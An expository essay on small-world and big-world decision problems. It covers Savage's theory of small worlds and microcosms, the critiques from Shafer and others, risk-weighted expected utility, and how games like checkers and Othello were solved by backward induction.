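# Small-world and big-world decision problems: how complete a model of its environment an agent can hold

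## Decision problems and what a complete model of one contains

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program, should choose among acts when it is unsure of their consequences. The theory's central rule requires a description of the agent's situation, and an agent can describe some situations far more completely than others.

A player of tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) can describe the whole game. The board has nine cells, each empty or holding a nought or a cross, so it has at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, many of which never arise in play. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. A patient player can follow every line of play to its end and find a strategy that never loses. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, groups the game with sudoku and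 mathematics exercises as a well-defined problem with a perfect solution, and adds that typical decisions are nothing like this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the choice of whether to go into politics as an example of a far-reaching decision. Someone making this choice cannot list the offices that may fall vacant in fifteen years, or the issues candidates will then be campaigning on. She has only a vague idea of how winning office would affect her marriage. By then she will also want different things, partly because of what she chooses now. Unlike the tic-tac-toe player, who can finish the analysis before making a move, she has to choose with most of it undone and no clear idea of how much is missing.

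### Acts, states and consequences

A decision problem consists of a set of available acts, a set of possible states of the world, and a consequence for each act in each state. States are conditions that matter to the choice and that the agent does not control. Exactly one state is true, and the agent may not know which.

In her introductory chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. Her acts are to go or to stay at home, and her states are that the boat is seaworthy or that it is not. In her decision table, each consequence has a utility, a number for how much she values it, and each state has a probability, a number for how likely she thinks it is.

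| | Boat seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Boat not seaworthy (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on a boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. For an act A and states S₁ to Sₘ, with O(A, Sⱼ) for the consequence of A in state Sⱼ:

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O(A, S₁)) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(O(A, Sₘ))

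Living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, and staying has an expected utility of 100. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which here is living on the boat. With these utilities, that remains the better choice as long as the probability that the boat is seaworthy exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

Utilities have to convey more than a ranking. Suppose one pair of consequences has utilities 2 and 4, another has 0 and 5, and each consequence in a pair is equally likely. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if utilities showed only a ranking, the agent could replace the 5 with 10 without changing the order, and the second pair would then have the higher average, 5 against 3. The solution, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to measure utility with gambles. In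 the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, as with temperature.

Probabilities are sometimes given, as in roulette, but more often the agent has to supply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she must still judge how far to trust them and whether they apply that day, so the probabilities she uses are her own degrees of belief.

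### Choices in sequence

Most decisions lead to further decisions. A decision tree has a branching point for each choice, with one branch per available act. It also has a branching point for each chance event, with a probability on each branch. The consequences are at the tips.

The standard illustration is Ulysses, who must sail past an island of sirens whose song makes sailors want to stay forever. He can have his crew tie him to the mast and get home somewhat humiliated, or he can sail unbound and choose, once he hears the song, between staying on the island and sailing home with his dignity intact. Suppose home with dignity is worth 10 to him, home with humiliation 7, and the island 0. A naive Ulysses sails unbound because he could then get 10. The better method works backwards from the final choices. At each one, the agent predicts which act it would actually take, assigns that act's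 value to the choice, and then moves to the choice before. Ulysses knows the song would make him choose to stay, so sailing unbound is worth 0 and the mast is worth 7. If he instead expected to sail home with probability q, sailing unbound would be worth 10q, which is more than 7 only if q is above 0.7.

A policy is a rule that gives an act for every situation the agent may meet. Listing the policies turns a tree back into a table in which each row is a policy instead of a single act, and the expected-utility formula applies as before. But the table can be very large, since an agent that may face 20 situations, with two acts available in each, has 2^20 policies to compare, or just over a million.

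Trees are also wasteful, because they grow a separate branch for every history. In tic-tac-toe a player can take the centre and then an edge, or the edge and then the centre, and arrive at the same position, and the best next move does not depend on the order. A Markov decision process exploits this. It consists of a set of states, a set of acts, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that act a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for taking that act there. The Markov property is that these probabilities depend on the present state and act alone, whatever came earlier. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. (The word "state" has shifted its meaning here. In the boat table it was a fixed fact about which the agent was uncertain; in a Markov decision process it is the condition things are in now, which changes from step to step.) The value V of a state under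 the best policy satisfies

V(s) = the maximum over acts a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

Suppose Thoma keeps her boat indefinitely, and each year it is either sound or damaged. Sailing a sound boat brings a reward of 10 and a one-in-two chance of damage by the next year. Sailing a damaged boat brings 2 and leaves it damaged. A year in the repair yard brings no reward and returns the boat sound. With γ = 0.9, the equation gives a value of about 69 for a sound boat and 62 for a damaged one. The best policy is to sail when the boat is sound and repair it when it is damaged, although repairing earns less that year than sailing would. If the owner never repairs, a sound boat is worth only about 34.5. The best policy needs just two rules to cover every future year, whereas a decision tree would keep branching indefinitely.

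All of this assumes that the owner can see which state the boat is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, she gets only observations that are evidence about the hull, such as whether the bilge is dry. The latest observation no longer contains everything relevant, since ten damp mornings are stronger evidence of damage than one. The agent's entire history of observations and acts does have the Markov property, as *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. But with two acts and two observations there are 4^20 possible histories after twenty steps, over a trillion, and with no limit on the number of steps there are infinitely many, so the agent has to compress them. If the owner knows all the probabilities in the model, she can do this without losing relevant information by keeping one number, her current probability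 that the hull is damaged, and revising it by Bayes' rule after each observation. With a thousand possible states she would need 999 such numbers. If she does not know the probabilities, she cannot make these revisions.

### Four requirements

An agent that wants to solve a table, a tree or a Markov decision process and then rely on the answer needs the following.

1. It has listed every state that is relevant to the choice.
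2. It knows the consequence of each act in each state, or at least has a probability for each consequence that might follow.
3. It can compute the best act with the time and memory it has.
4. It stands outside what it is modelling, so that its own workings are no part of the states.

The tic-tac-toe player meets all four conditions, while the would-be politician arguably meets none. The problems in the following sections fail them one by one. It is debatable whether the four conditions are separate.

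Thoma calls her own table "hopelessly underspecified" because its states leave out whether her money will last the year, which she also cares about. Suppose the 0.5 probability of a seaworthy boat splits into 0.35 for a boat that floats and money that lasts, still worth 200, and 0.15 for a boat that floats and money that runs out, worth 60. The expected utility of going falls to 70 + 9 + 10 = 89, and she should stay at home. The original arithmetic was correct, but the table was incomplete. Thoma knew about the money and could add a column for it. Hammond uses the siren story to illustrate a worse case, in which the agent's model leaves out significant possibilities and even flawless maximisation within that model can end in disaster.

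An agent can fail to meet the requirement on consequences and probabilities in more than one way. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, uses "option uncertainty" for cases where the agent cannot say which of several consequences an act would have in a given state, and "ambiguity" for cases where it cannot settle on one probability for each state. Her example of ambiguity is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A strict Bayesian will answer that the agent should still pick a number, presumably 1/3. Drechsler disagrees because she thinks a number picked for lack of evidence should not count the same as one based on observed frequencies. If the Bayesian is right, an agent facing ambiguity can always complete its table, though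 some of the entries will be arbitrary.

Chess shows that an agent can have a complete model of a problem and still lack the computation to solve it. A player knows all the rules, which fit on a page or two and describe the game completely. Yet Hammond observes that even the strongest programs can fully analyse only a small proportion of the possible continuations, and the best opening move is still unknown. Which problems have a tractable algorithm, meaning one that runs within the agent's available time and memory, is a separate subject.

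The last requirement is easy to overlook because the layout of the table assumes it. Acts go in the rows, states of the world go in the columns, and the agent is outside the table. Ulysses' problem already fits this layout less neatly. When he reasons backwards, he is uncertain about what he will do later, so his later choice becomes a column. He handles this by predicting his later self much as he would predict the weather, which works because the self making the prediction is earlier than the self being predicted. The method fails when an agent has to predict the reasoning it is doing now.

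### Small, large, grand and big worlds

From here on, a problem is small-world if the agent can, within its resources, hold a complete model of it and compute a best act from that model. Otherwise it is big-world. This depends on the agent as well as the problem, so the same problem may be small-world for a computer and big-world for a person with a pencil.

Several literatures have their own words for roughly this contrast. "Grand world" comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the standard theory. It means the one maximally detailed problem that covers everything a person could care about. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, follows Savage in using proverbs to draw the line. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. Binmore's large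 world is close to a big-world problem. "Big world" itself comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the big world hypothesis of Javed and Sutton (2024) as the claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) considers a sequence of increasingly complex environments and counts the world as small if the agent's cognitive resources grow faster than the complexity does, in which case the lowest loss the agent can achieve shrinks to zero. "Small-world networks", graphs in which a short chain of links joins almost any two points, are unrelated.

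Writers in Savage's tradition also use "small-world decision problem" for any coarse table that stands in for the grand-world problem, as Thoma does for her boat table. In that usage every decision has a small-world version, because anyone can draw a table for it with two rows and two columns. But the decision is a small-world problem in the sense defined above only if the table leaves out nothing that would change the answer, and Thoma's had no column for money.

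## Savage's small worlds and the grand world

Thoma could fix her boat table by adding a column for money, but the table would still leave out other things, and she would have to decide whether they mattered. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972), Savage tried to work out when a person can rely on a table that leaves most things out, and by his own account he only partly succeeded.

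Savage defines the world as the object the person is concerned about, and a state as a description of it "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". If the object is a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, there are 2^12 = 4,096 states. If the object is only the one brown egg in the dozen, there are two states, and the state in which the brown egg is rotten corresponds to 2,048 states of the whole dozen. A smaller world in this sense covers every possibility but ignores some of the differences between them. Savage also lets a person drop states she regards as virtually impossible.

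In Savage's best-known example, a man making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl. He can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, but he may also not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage replies that there are then four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Savage thought it obvious that adding states could always remove uncertainty about consequences, but Drechsler denies this. The man will also have to decide what to do about breakfast if the omelet is ruined. Savage therefore splits the act of breaking the egg into the bowl into several acts, which differ in what the man does if the omelet is ruined, such as having toast or taking the family to a restaurant.

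### Two proverbs

Both replies make the table larger, and this can go on indefinitely. In the end the person would have to list every possible policy for the rest of her life, down to the smallest detail, set each against every state of the world, and choose one now. Savage sums up this demand in the proverb "Look before you leap", and he calls the attempt to meet it in full "utterly ridiculous". His objection is that the task is far beyond human ability, not that she might regret her plan if events turned out differently. He thinks it is beyond us even for a picnic or a game of chess, with the states and acts cut down as far as is reasonable.

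Savage also saw some truth in the opposing proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Looking ahead takes time and costs money, and countless bridges are not worth crossing unless one reaches them. He therefore kept looking before leaping as his method but applied it to one artificially small world at a time. In his book, "utterly ridiculous" describes the attempt to plan a whole life, but Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads it as a ban on using the theory outside small worlds. Savage could give no criteria for selecting a small world, but he suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience, in which people agree quite well in practice.

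### The grand decision and Jones's car

Later in the book, Savage returns to the problem with an extreme idealisation in which a person makes only one decision, how to live, once and for all. He talks about this grand decision "tongue in cheek", but he needs it as a standard for the isolated problems into which people divide it. The theory is realistic only if some of those problems reproduce the grand decision's structure.

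In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. In the simplest analysis, Jones is choosing among three certain enjoyments. But the convertible is more fragile, and its advantages outweigh this only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm and scenic part of the country. If someone in his family is about to fall ill, he should buy neither car, and if heavy inflation is coming, he should put his money into almost anything durable. Even "owning a convertible" is therefore not a certain outcome, and Savage concludes that the consequences in an everyday decision table are themselves gambles.

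Savage defines a small world by dividing the grand world's states into cells. Each state belongs to exactly one cell, and each cell counts as a single small-world state. A small-world consequence is a grand-world act, because its worth still depends on the grand-world state. Owning a convertible, for example, is worth one amount if a holiday goes ahead and another if it does not. A small-world act assigns one of these consequences to each cell, as a lottery ticket assigns a prize to each possible draw. To find what a ticket is worth in a grand-world state, one finds the cell that contains the state, then the prize the ticket pays in that cell, then the worth of that prize in that state. At both levels, acts are functions from states to consequences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that this format is poorly suited to agents who must model themselves.

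### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven postulates chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities. Her choices between bets determine these probabilities. If she prefers winning a prize when it rains to winning the same prize when it snows, she treats rain as more probable. This works only if her ranking of the events does not depend on the prize, which is one of the postulates. Other postulates require that learning an event never reverses her preference between two prizes, and that the states can be divided into events that are each as improbable as one likes.

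Savage calls a small world a microcosm if the person's preferences among small-world acts satisfy his postulates and the probabilities and utilities those preferences reveal agree with those of the grand world. Agreement means that each cell's probability equals the total probability of the grand-world states inside it, and each prize's utility equals its expected worth in the grand world. He calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if the preferences satisfy the postulates, whether or not the probabilities and utilities agree. He thought one could easily enlarge almost any small world into a pseudo-microcosm, but getting from there to a real microcosm is harder.

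Suppose Jones can bet, for cash prizes, on whether prices will hold steady or double over the coming year. He considers the two outcomes equally likely. A thousand dollars buys twice as much if prices hold, so it is worth 2 to him in that case and 1 if prices double. The value of other sums is proportional.

| Ticket | Worth if prices hold | Worth if prices double | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
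| $1,000 if prices hold | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $1,000 if prices double | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $2,000 if prices double | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $1,000 in either case | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Jones is indifferent between receiving $1,000 if prices hold steady and $2,000 if prices double, and he considers the two price outcomes equally likely. In the small world, however, a prize is just a sum of money, and $2,000 has twice the utility of $1,000. His indifference therefore implies probabilities of 2/3 for steady prices and 1/3 for doubled prices.

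Savage's derivation is general. Take two prizes, g and the better prize h, and a ticket that pays h if event B occurs and g if it does not. Write P for the grand-world probabilities and E for expected worth in the grand world. The expected worth of the ticket is

E(g) + P(B) · E(h − g | B)

where the last factor is the average advantage of h over g when B occurs. A person who ranks events by betting on them with these prizes therefore ranks them by P(B) · E(h − g | B), and not by P(B). If we divide by E(h − g), so that the numbers add up to 1, we get the probability her bets reveal:

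Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

If g is nothing and h is $1,000, the formula gives (1/2 × 2) / 1.5 = 2/3 for steady prices and (1/2 × 1) / 1.5 = 1/3 for doubled prices.

Two cells alone do not strictly satisfy the postulates, because one cannot divide them into ever less probable events. Savage's own illustration avoids this problem. His grand world is a unit square with probability spread evenly over it, and his small-world states are the vertical lines that make up the square. The prizes are zero and multiples of a single function h. Let h be 2 over the left half of the square and 1 over the right half, so that it averages 1.5. The revealed probability density is then 2/1.5 = 4/3 on the left and 1/1.5 = 2/3 on the right. Each half is 1/2 wide, so their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3.

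The utilities are correct in every pseudo-microcosm, which surprised Savage somewhat. A thousand dollars has its grand-world average utility of 1.5, and multiplying that by Jones's revealed probability of 2/3 gives 1, the correct value of the ticket that pays if prices hold. So Jones chooses correctly among his tickets. Errors arise when someone treats his revealed probabilities as a forecast, or when Jones combines accurate probabilities with his small-world utilities. If he multiplies the accurate probability of 1/2 by 1.5, he will value the ticket that pays if prices hold and the ticket that pays if prices double at 0.75 each, and he may swap the better ticket for the worse.

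### Why Jones cannot see the error

Jones cannot find the mistake by examining his choices, because they violate none of the postulates. Comparing his bets with bets on a device whose odds he knows doesn't help either. He would be indifferent between $1,000 if prices hold and $1,000 if he draws a white ball from an urn in which two out of three balls are white. Money is worth 1.5 to him on average whichever ball he draws, so the urn bet is worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, the same as the bet on prices. He could ask himself what he believes, but Savage wanted preferences to show in decisions and distrusted answers to introspective questions.

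Suppose someone also offers Jones a crate of wine, which is worth the same to him whatever happens to prices. He does not care whether he wins the wine when prices hold or when they double, but he still prefers to win cash when they hold. His ranking of the two events now depends on the prize, which violates one of Savage's postulates. But we cannot tell from his choices which prize has constant worth. His choices fit equally well with a probability of 2/3 that prices hold and 1/3 that they double, cash of constant worth, and wine that is worth twice as much when prices double.

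The condition that would rule the error out is that the difference in worth between any two prizes has the same average whatever happens in the small world:

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′) for all prizes f and f′ and every event B with positive probability

Once the postulates hold, Savage needs only one pair of prizes of unequal worth to satisfy this condition, and two prizes of constant worth do so automatically. But knowing that a prize has the same worth in every grand-world state requires knowing a good deal about the grand world. Savage admits that he cannot see how to verify the condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He says a conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced him to admit that the idea of a grand-world consequence has the same problem.

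Savage did not think that people are often misled. The numbers drawn in a lottery affect an ordinary person's life only through the lottery's rules, so a car is worth the same to the winner whichever number comes up. In such cases the draw is statistically independent of everything that makes the prizes valuable, and the condition holds. This argument works well for casinos and lotteries, but it is much weaker for inflation, illness or war, which change what the prizes are worth as well as who gets them.

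### Whether refining the table changes the preference

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, objects more generally that people construct their small worlds, and construct their probabilities and preferences while working within them. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, in which a person compares her problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. Sometimes the analogy is convincing, and sometimes another argument is better. Shafer also argues that Savage's case for the postulates relies on assumptions about people's preferences that experiments have refuted, so its defenders cannot dismiss evidence of people violating the postulates as irrelevant.

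Drechsler reports Shafer's refinement of the omelet problem, in which the man has a guest who can recognise an omelet made entirely from fresh eggs, meaning those less than 36 hours old. Each state in Savage's table then splits in two, according to whether the eggs are fresh or stale, and "five-egg omelet" could mean two different meals.

As with Thoma's boat, the finer table can reverse the choice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a five-egg omelet is worth 15 if the eggs are fresh and 5 if they are stale. The two are equally likely, so the omelet is worth 10 in the coarse table. The sixth egg is rotten with probability 0.1, and having to wash a saucer reduces the value of the outcome by 0.75. Using the saucer saves a five-egg omelet one time in ten, which is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 in the coarse table, so the man should use it. Now suppose that all the eggs come from one box and that only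 a stale box contains rotten eggs. Any omelet the saucer saves is then stale, so in the finer table using the saucer is worth only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. This is less than the 0.75 lost by washing it, so he should break the egg straight into the bowl.

Savage's ideal person would not make this switch. By definition, she takes her preferences among small-world acts from her preferences among the corresponding grand-world acts, so she would have preferred the bowl from the start. The man in the kitchen has no grand-world preferences to draw on. He works out what he prefers from his decision table, and a different table can lead him to a different preference. This is why Shafer's emphasis on construction matters.

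*Statistical Science* published *Savage Revisited* with a discussion. Savage's book already contains one possible reply to the paper, which is that in principle using the larger of two worlds does no harm. If the refined table gives a different answer, the man has learned something and should follow it. This is right about the omelet, but it does not tell him when to stop refining. Drechsler reports that Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and thought it impossible to verify whether small-world probabilities match it. Savage himself was not sure that a final table existed. Modica's *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (1991) quotes a letter to the economist Robert Aumann in which Savage wrote of an ultimate analysis that "probably it does not exist".

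Modica drops the comparison with the grand world and asks how an agent should choose if she suspects that her table has missed something. Savage's theory treats receiving a consequence as equivalent to performing an act that leads to it in every state. Modica's agent instead values an act that leads to a good consequence in every listed state slightly below the consequence itself, and an act that leads to a bad one slightly above it, because her table may be wrong. A factor between 0 and 1 measures how far she trusts her model. If the factor is 0.8 and a neutral consequence is worth 0, an act that seems certain to bring a consequence worth 10 is worth 8. She can at least apply this rule without a grand world, though she still has to find the factor.

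Two other proposals stay closer to Savage. In *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with “Small Worlds”*, a person forms a small world for each situation from the events that seem relevant to the act she is considering. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) consider an agent whose awareness grows over time and look for conditions under which the agent's limited picture is adequate for a given decision.

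### Replacing a branch with a number

Despite these difficulties, small worlds are convenient for calculating expected utility, because an agent can replace an uncertain outcome with its expected worth and get the same answer. Suppose the convertible is worth 8 to Jones if he gets his holiday and 2 if he does not, each with probability 1/2. Its expected worth is 5. He considers a ticket that gives him an even chance of the convertible or a prize worth 10. He can follow every path to its end and get 1/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 10 = 7.5, or he can write 5 in place of the convertible and get 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 10 = 7.5. The two methods always agree because expected utility is an average, and one can average within groups first and then average the groups.

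Jones can therefore think about the holiday once, write down a single number, and ignore the holiday in every later calculation that involves the car. In a decision tree, the number replaces a subtree. Hammond uses such subjective evaluations for trees that the agent has had to cut short. Savage points out that a prize such as cash usually brings a further choice of what to buy, and he suggests representing the set of available acts by the best one.

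The number has to be the expected worth of the subtree given that the agent reaches it. In the bets on prices, a thousand dollars counts as 2 on the branch where prices hold and 1 on the branch where they double. If Jones wrote 1.5 on both branches and kept the probabilities at 1/2, he would repeat the earlier mistake.

People who dislike risk more than expected utility allows for may have to give up this shortcut. Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, is meant for agents who care about how an act's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, starts from the utility of the worst, and adds each improvement after multiplying it by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ,

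REU = u₁ + r(p₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives little weight to unlikely improvements.

For such an agent the convertible is worth 2 + (1/2)² × 6 = 3.5, so she prefers a certain prize worth 4. Suppose instead that she has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10, and otherwise gets whichever of the two she chose in advance. This gamble is worth 4 + (1/2)² × 6 = 5.5 if she chose the certain prize, and 2 + (3/4)² × 6 + (1/2)² × 2 = 5.875 if she chose the convertible. She now prefers the convertible, although neither the convertible nor the certain prize has changed. An expected-utility maximiser prefers the convertible in both cases, by 5 to 4 in the first and 7.5 to 7 in the second.

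The objection to the theory is that every real choice is a branch of a larger gamble, the rest of the person's life. If the worth of a branch depends on what is on the other branches, she cannot assign a number to the convertible without considering them. A defender can reply that someone who cares about the overall spread of her prospects should consider them together, because judging one branch on its own ignores something she cares about. That seems a fair reply as far as rationality goes, but it requires her to draw up the table for a whole life, which Savage considered beyond human power.

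Someone who maximises expected utility over her whole life can appear not to do so in a small world. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) argues that Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximise expected utility in a small world only if the lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without independence, the axioms lead to a nonlinear rule that includes several earlier models of non-standard attitudes to risk as special cases.

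Suppose a woman's income next year is equally likely to be 0 or 100, her utility is the square root of her total money, and someone offers her a free ticket with an even chance of paying 100. If the ticket pays exactly when her income is 0, she has 100 in every case, and her expected utility is 10. If it pays exactly when her income is 100, she has 0 or 200, and her expected utility is about 7.1. A decision table that covers only the ticket is the same in both cases. An observer who sees her pay far more for one ticket than for the other may conclude that she breaks the rules of expected utility, when she is following them with a larger table that includes her income.

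## Games, tractable algorithms and the small end of the spectrum

Jones could not tell whether his small world was reliable, because the value of a car or a sum of money depended on things he had left out. A board game does not have this problem, because its rules describe it completely. But Savage thought nobody could plan a whole game of chess. Whether chess is a small world therefore depends on whether "small" describes the list of possibilities or the work of computing an answer from it.

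### Backward induction

Ulysses' method of working backwards also solves games, where it goes by the name of backward induction. Suppose two players take turns to remove one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The pile starts with four counters. The analysis begins with the end of the game:

1. With no counters left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one.
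2. With one counter left, the player to move takes it and wins.
3. With two left, she takes both and wins.
4. With three left, she must leave either two or one, and her opponent wins from both. She loses.
5. With four left, she takes one, which leaves her opponent with three. She wins.

The first player should therefore take one counter and, on her next turn, take whatever remains. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, gives the general rule for games with two opposed players, no chance and no hidden information. For a position p and a legal move m that leads to position p·m,

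V(p) = the result, if the game is over at p
V(p) = the maximum over legal moves m of −V(p·m), otherwise

Here V(p) is the value for the player whose turn it is, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The minus sign appears because one player's gain is the other's loss. In the counter game, V(3) = max(−1, −1) = −1, and V(4) = max(1, −1) = 1.

Two shortcuts make the method practical for larger games. The first is to evaluate each position only once, even if many sequences of moves lead to it. A pile of 30 counters allows 1,346,269 sequences of play but only 31 positions. The second is to stop searching a position once its value is known. With four counters, a player who has found that taking one wins does not need to examine taking two. Alpha-beta search applies this idea to any game by tracking the result each side can already secure and skipping lines of play that cannot improve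 on it. If every position offers b moves and the search goes d moves deep, a full search visits about b^d positions, while alpha-beta search visits about b^(d/2) in the best case. With ten moves per position and a depth of twenty, that is ten billion positions instead of a hundred billion billion.

### Which games have solutions

Researchers distinguish several levels of solution to a game. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the opening position, possibly without a strategy for achieving it. A weak solution adds the strategy. A strong solution gives the result and the best play from every position that legal moves can reach.

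| Game | Positions | Result of perfect play | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 765 | Draw | Strongly solved |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Draw | Weakly solved in 2007 |
| Othello | about 10^28 | Draw, if the claim holds | Weak solution claimed in 2023 |
| Chess | 10^40 to 10^50 | Unknown | Unsolved |
| Go, 19 × 19 board | about 10^170 | Unknown | Unsolved |

The journalist Kenneth Chang gave the figure for tic-tac-toe in a news report on checkers. It is far below the 19,683 arrangements of noughts, crosses and blanks because rotations and reflections of a position count as one, and it excludes arrangements that cannot arise in play.

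In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) describe a computation that ran on and off from 1989, at its peak on more than 200 processors. They worked backward from the end of the game, evaluating every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. This gave them a database of 39 trillion positions with known results. They also searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached the database. Players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and lines reach the database early.

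To prove a draw, the team needed a strategy for each side that never loses. Such a strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make, but it needs only one good move of its own in each position. The forward search therefore examined about 10^14 positions, roughly one for every five million in the game. The proof does not cover the rest, and it may not show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake.

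A player who wants to punish mistakes needs more than a weak solution. She doesn't need a strong one, because she will never reach the positions that require mistakes by both sides. Takizawa uses the term "semi-strong" for a solution that covers only the positions she can reach, and computed one for Othello on a 6 × 6 board. An attempt to list every position that legal play can reach on the same board ran out of storage after listing more than four trillion.

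Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims that full-size Othello is a draw with perfect play. He started from the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves and used an existing program, Edax, to estimate the result of each. He then chose 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove that the opening position is a draw. Proving those predictions required exact results for about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares, which a modified Edax played out to the end. The whole search visited about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, over ten thousand times as many as the forward search for checkers.

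*Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, welcomed the result but noted that nobody had refereed or independently verified it. Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, written late in 2023 for the Information Processing Society of Japan, gave the same warning and added that Othello players already took a draw for granted. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), one participant doubted whether the changes to Edax kept the search exact. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, then read the modified code and approved it. His review is a useful check on one component, but it does not repeat the computation. Takizawa has published his code and data so that others can. The result is credible and matches what experts expected, but the table lists it as a claim because these sources report no replication.

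Chess is far from being solved. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that the number of positions in checkers is about the square root of the number in chess, and they expected chess to stay unsolved for a long time without new technology. Exact databases cover chess endings with up to seven pieces, and researchers have solved Go on a 7 × 7 board. Programs that beat every human at chess and full-size Go rely on approximation, which does not guarantee that their moves are the best.

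### Two readings of "small"

In a footnote to his paper on the foundations of decision theory, Binmore says that a game is a small world in Savage's sense "almost by definition". The rules fix every possibility, so nothing can happen that the players have not already listed. On this reading, all five games in the table are small, and the differences between them are engineering differences.

This reading is partly right. A chess player who runs out of time knows that she has left continuations of the position unexamined, and a faster computer would examine more of them. The would-be politician doesn't know what she has failed to consider, and a faster computer wouldn't help her find out. The reading also gives every game a fixed size, whereas if size depended on the agent's resources, chess might become small when someone buys new hardware.

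A player's best choice can depend on her opponent as well as on the rules of the game. Backward induction finds the best result she can guarantee against any opponent. In tic-tac-toe that result is a draw, which she can guarantee from any opening move. If she is playing a child and wants to win, the best opening depends on which mistakes the child is likely to make, and the rules do not include those probabilities. Game theorists often fill this gap by assuming that each player reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same. Binmore's footnote is about the use of Bayesian decision theory in game theory, where such assumptions are common, so he may not have meant it to apply to a person playing chess.

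In his main text, Binmore requires more of Savage's small world than a list of possibilities. The decision-maker must also have worked out in advance what every piece of information she might receive would imply, and adjusted her judgements until they are consistent. In a large world, he says, this is beyond our capacity. No human player has examined chess in that way, so by this standard chess would be a large world for all of us.

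Some games have complete rules but equilibrium strategies that no algorithm can compute, however fast the computer. Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, recalls that Michael Rabin proved this in 1957. Binmore proved a similar result in 1987. If complete rules were enough to make a world small, these games would be small worlds, even though no computer could work out an equilibrium strategy before playing. Rust doubts that such results matter much in practice, because they show only that such games exist, and the games people actually play may not be among them. The results still count against a definition that is supposed to cover every game.

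The case for the resource-relative reading can be set out in three premises.

1. A problem is small for an agent if the agent can look before it leaps, which means working out what its acts would lead to before it chooses one.
2. What an agent can work out depends on its time and memory.
3. Working it out means running an algorithm on a model of the problem.

A problem with a complete model is at the small end of the spectrum for an agent if the agent has a tractable algorithm for it, meaning one that solves the problem within the agent's resources.

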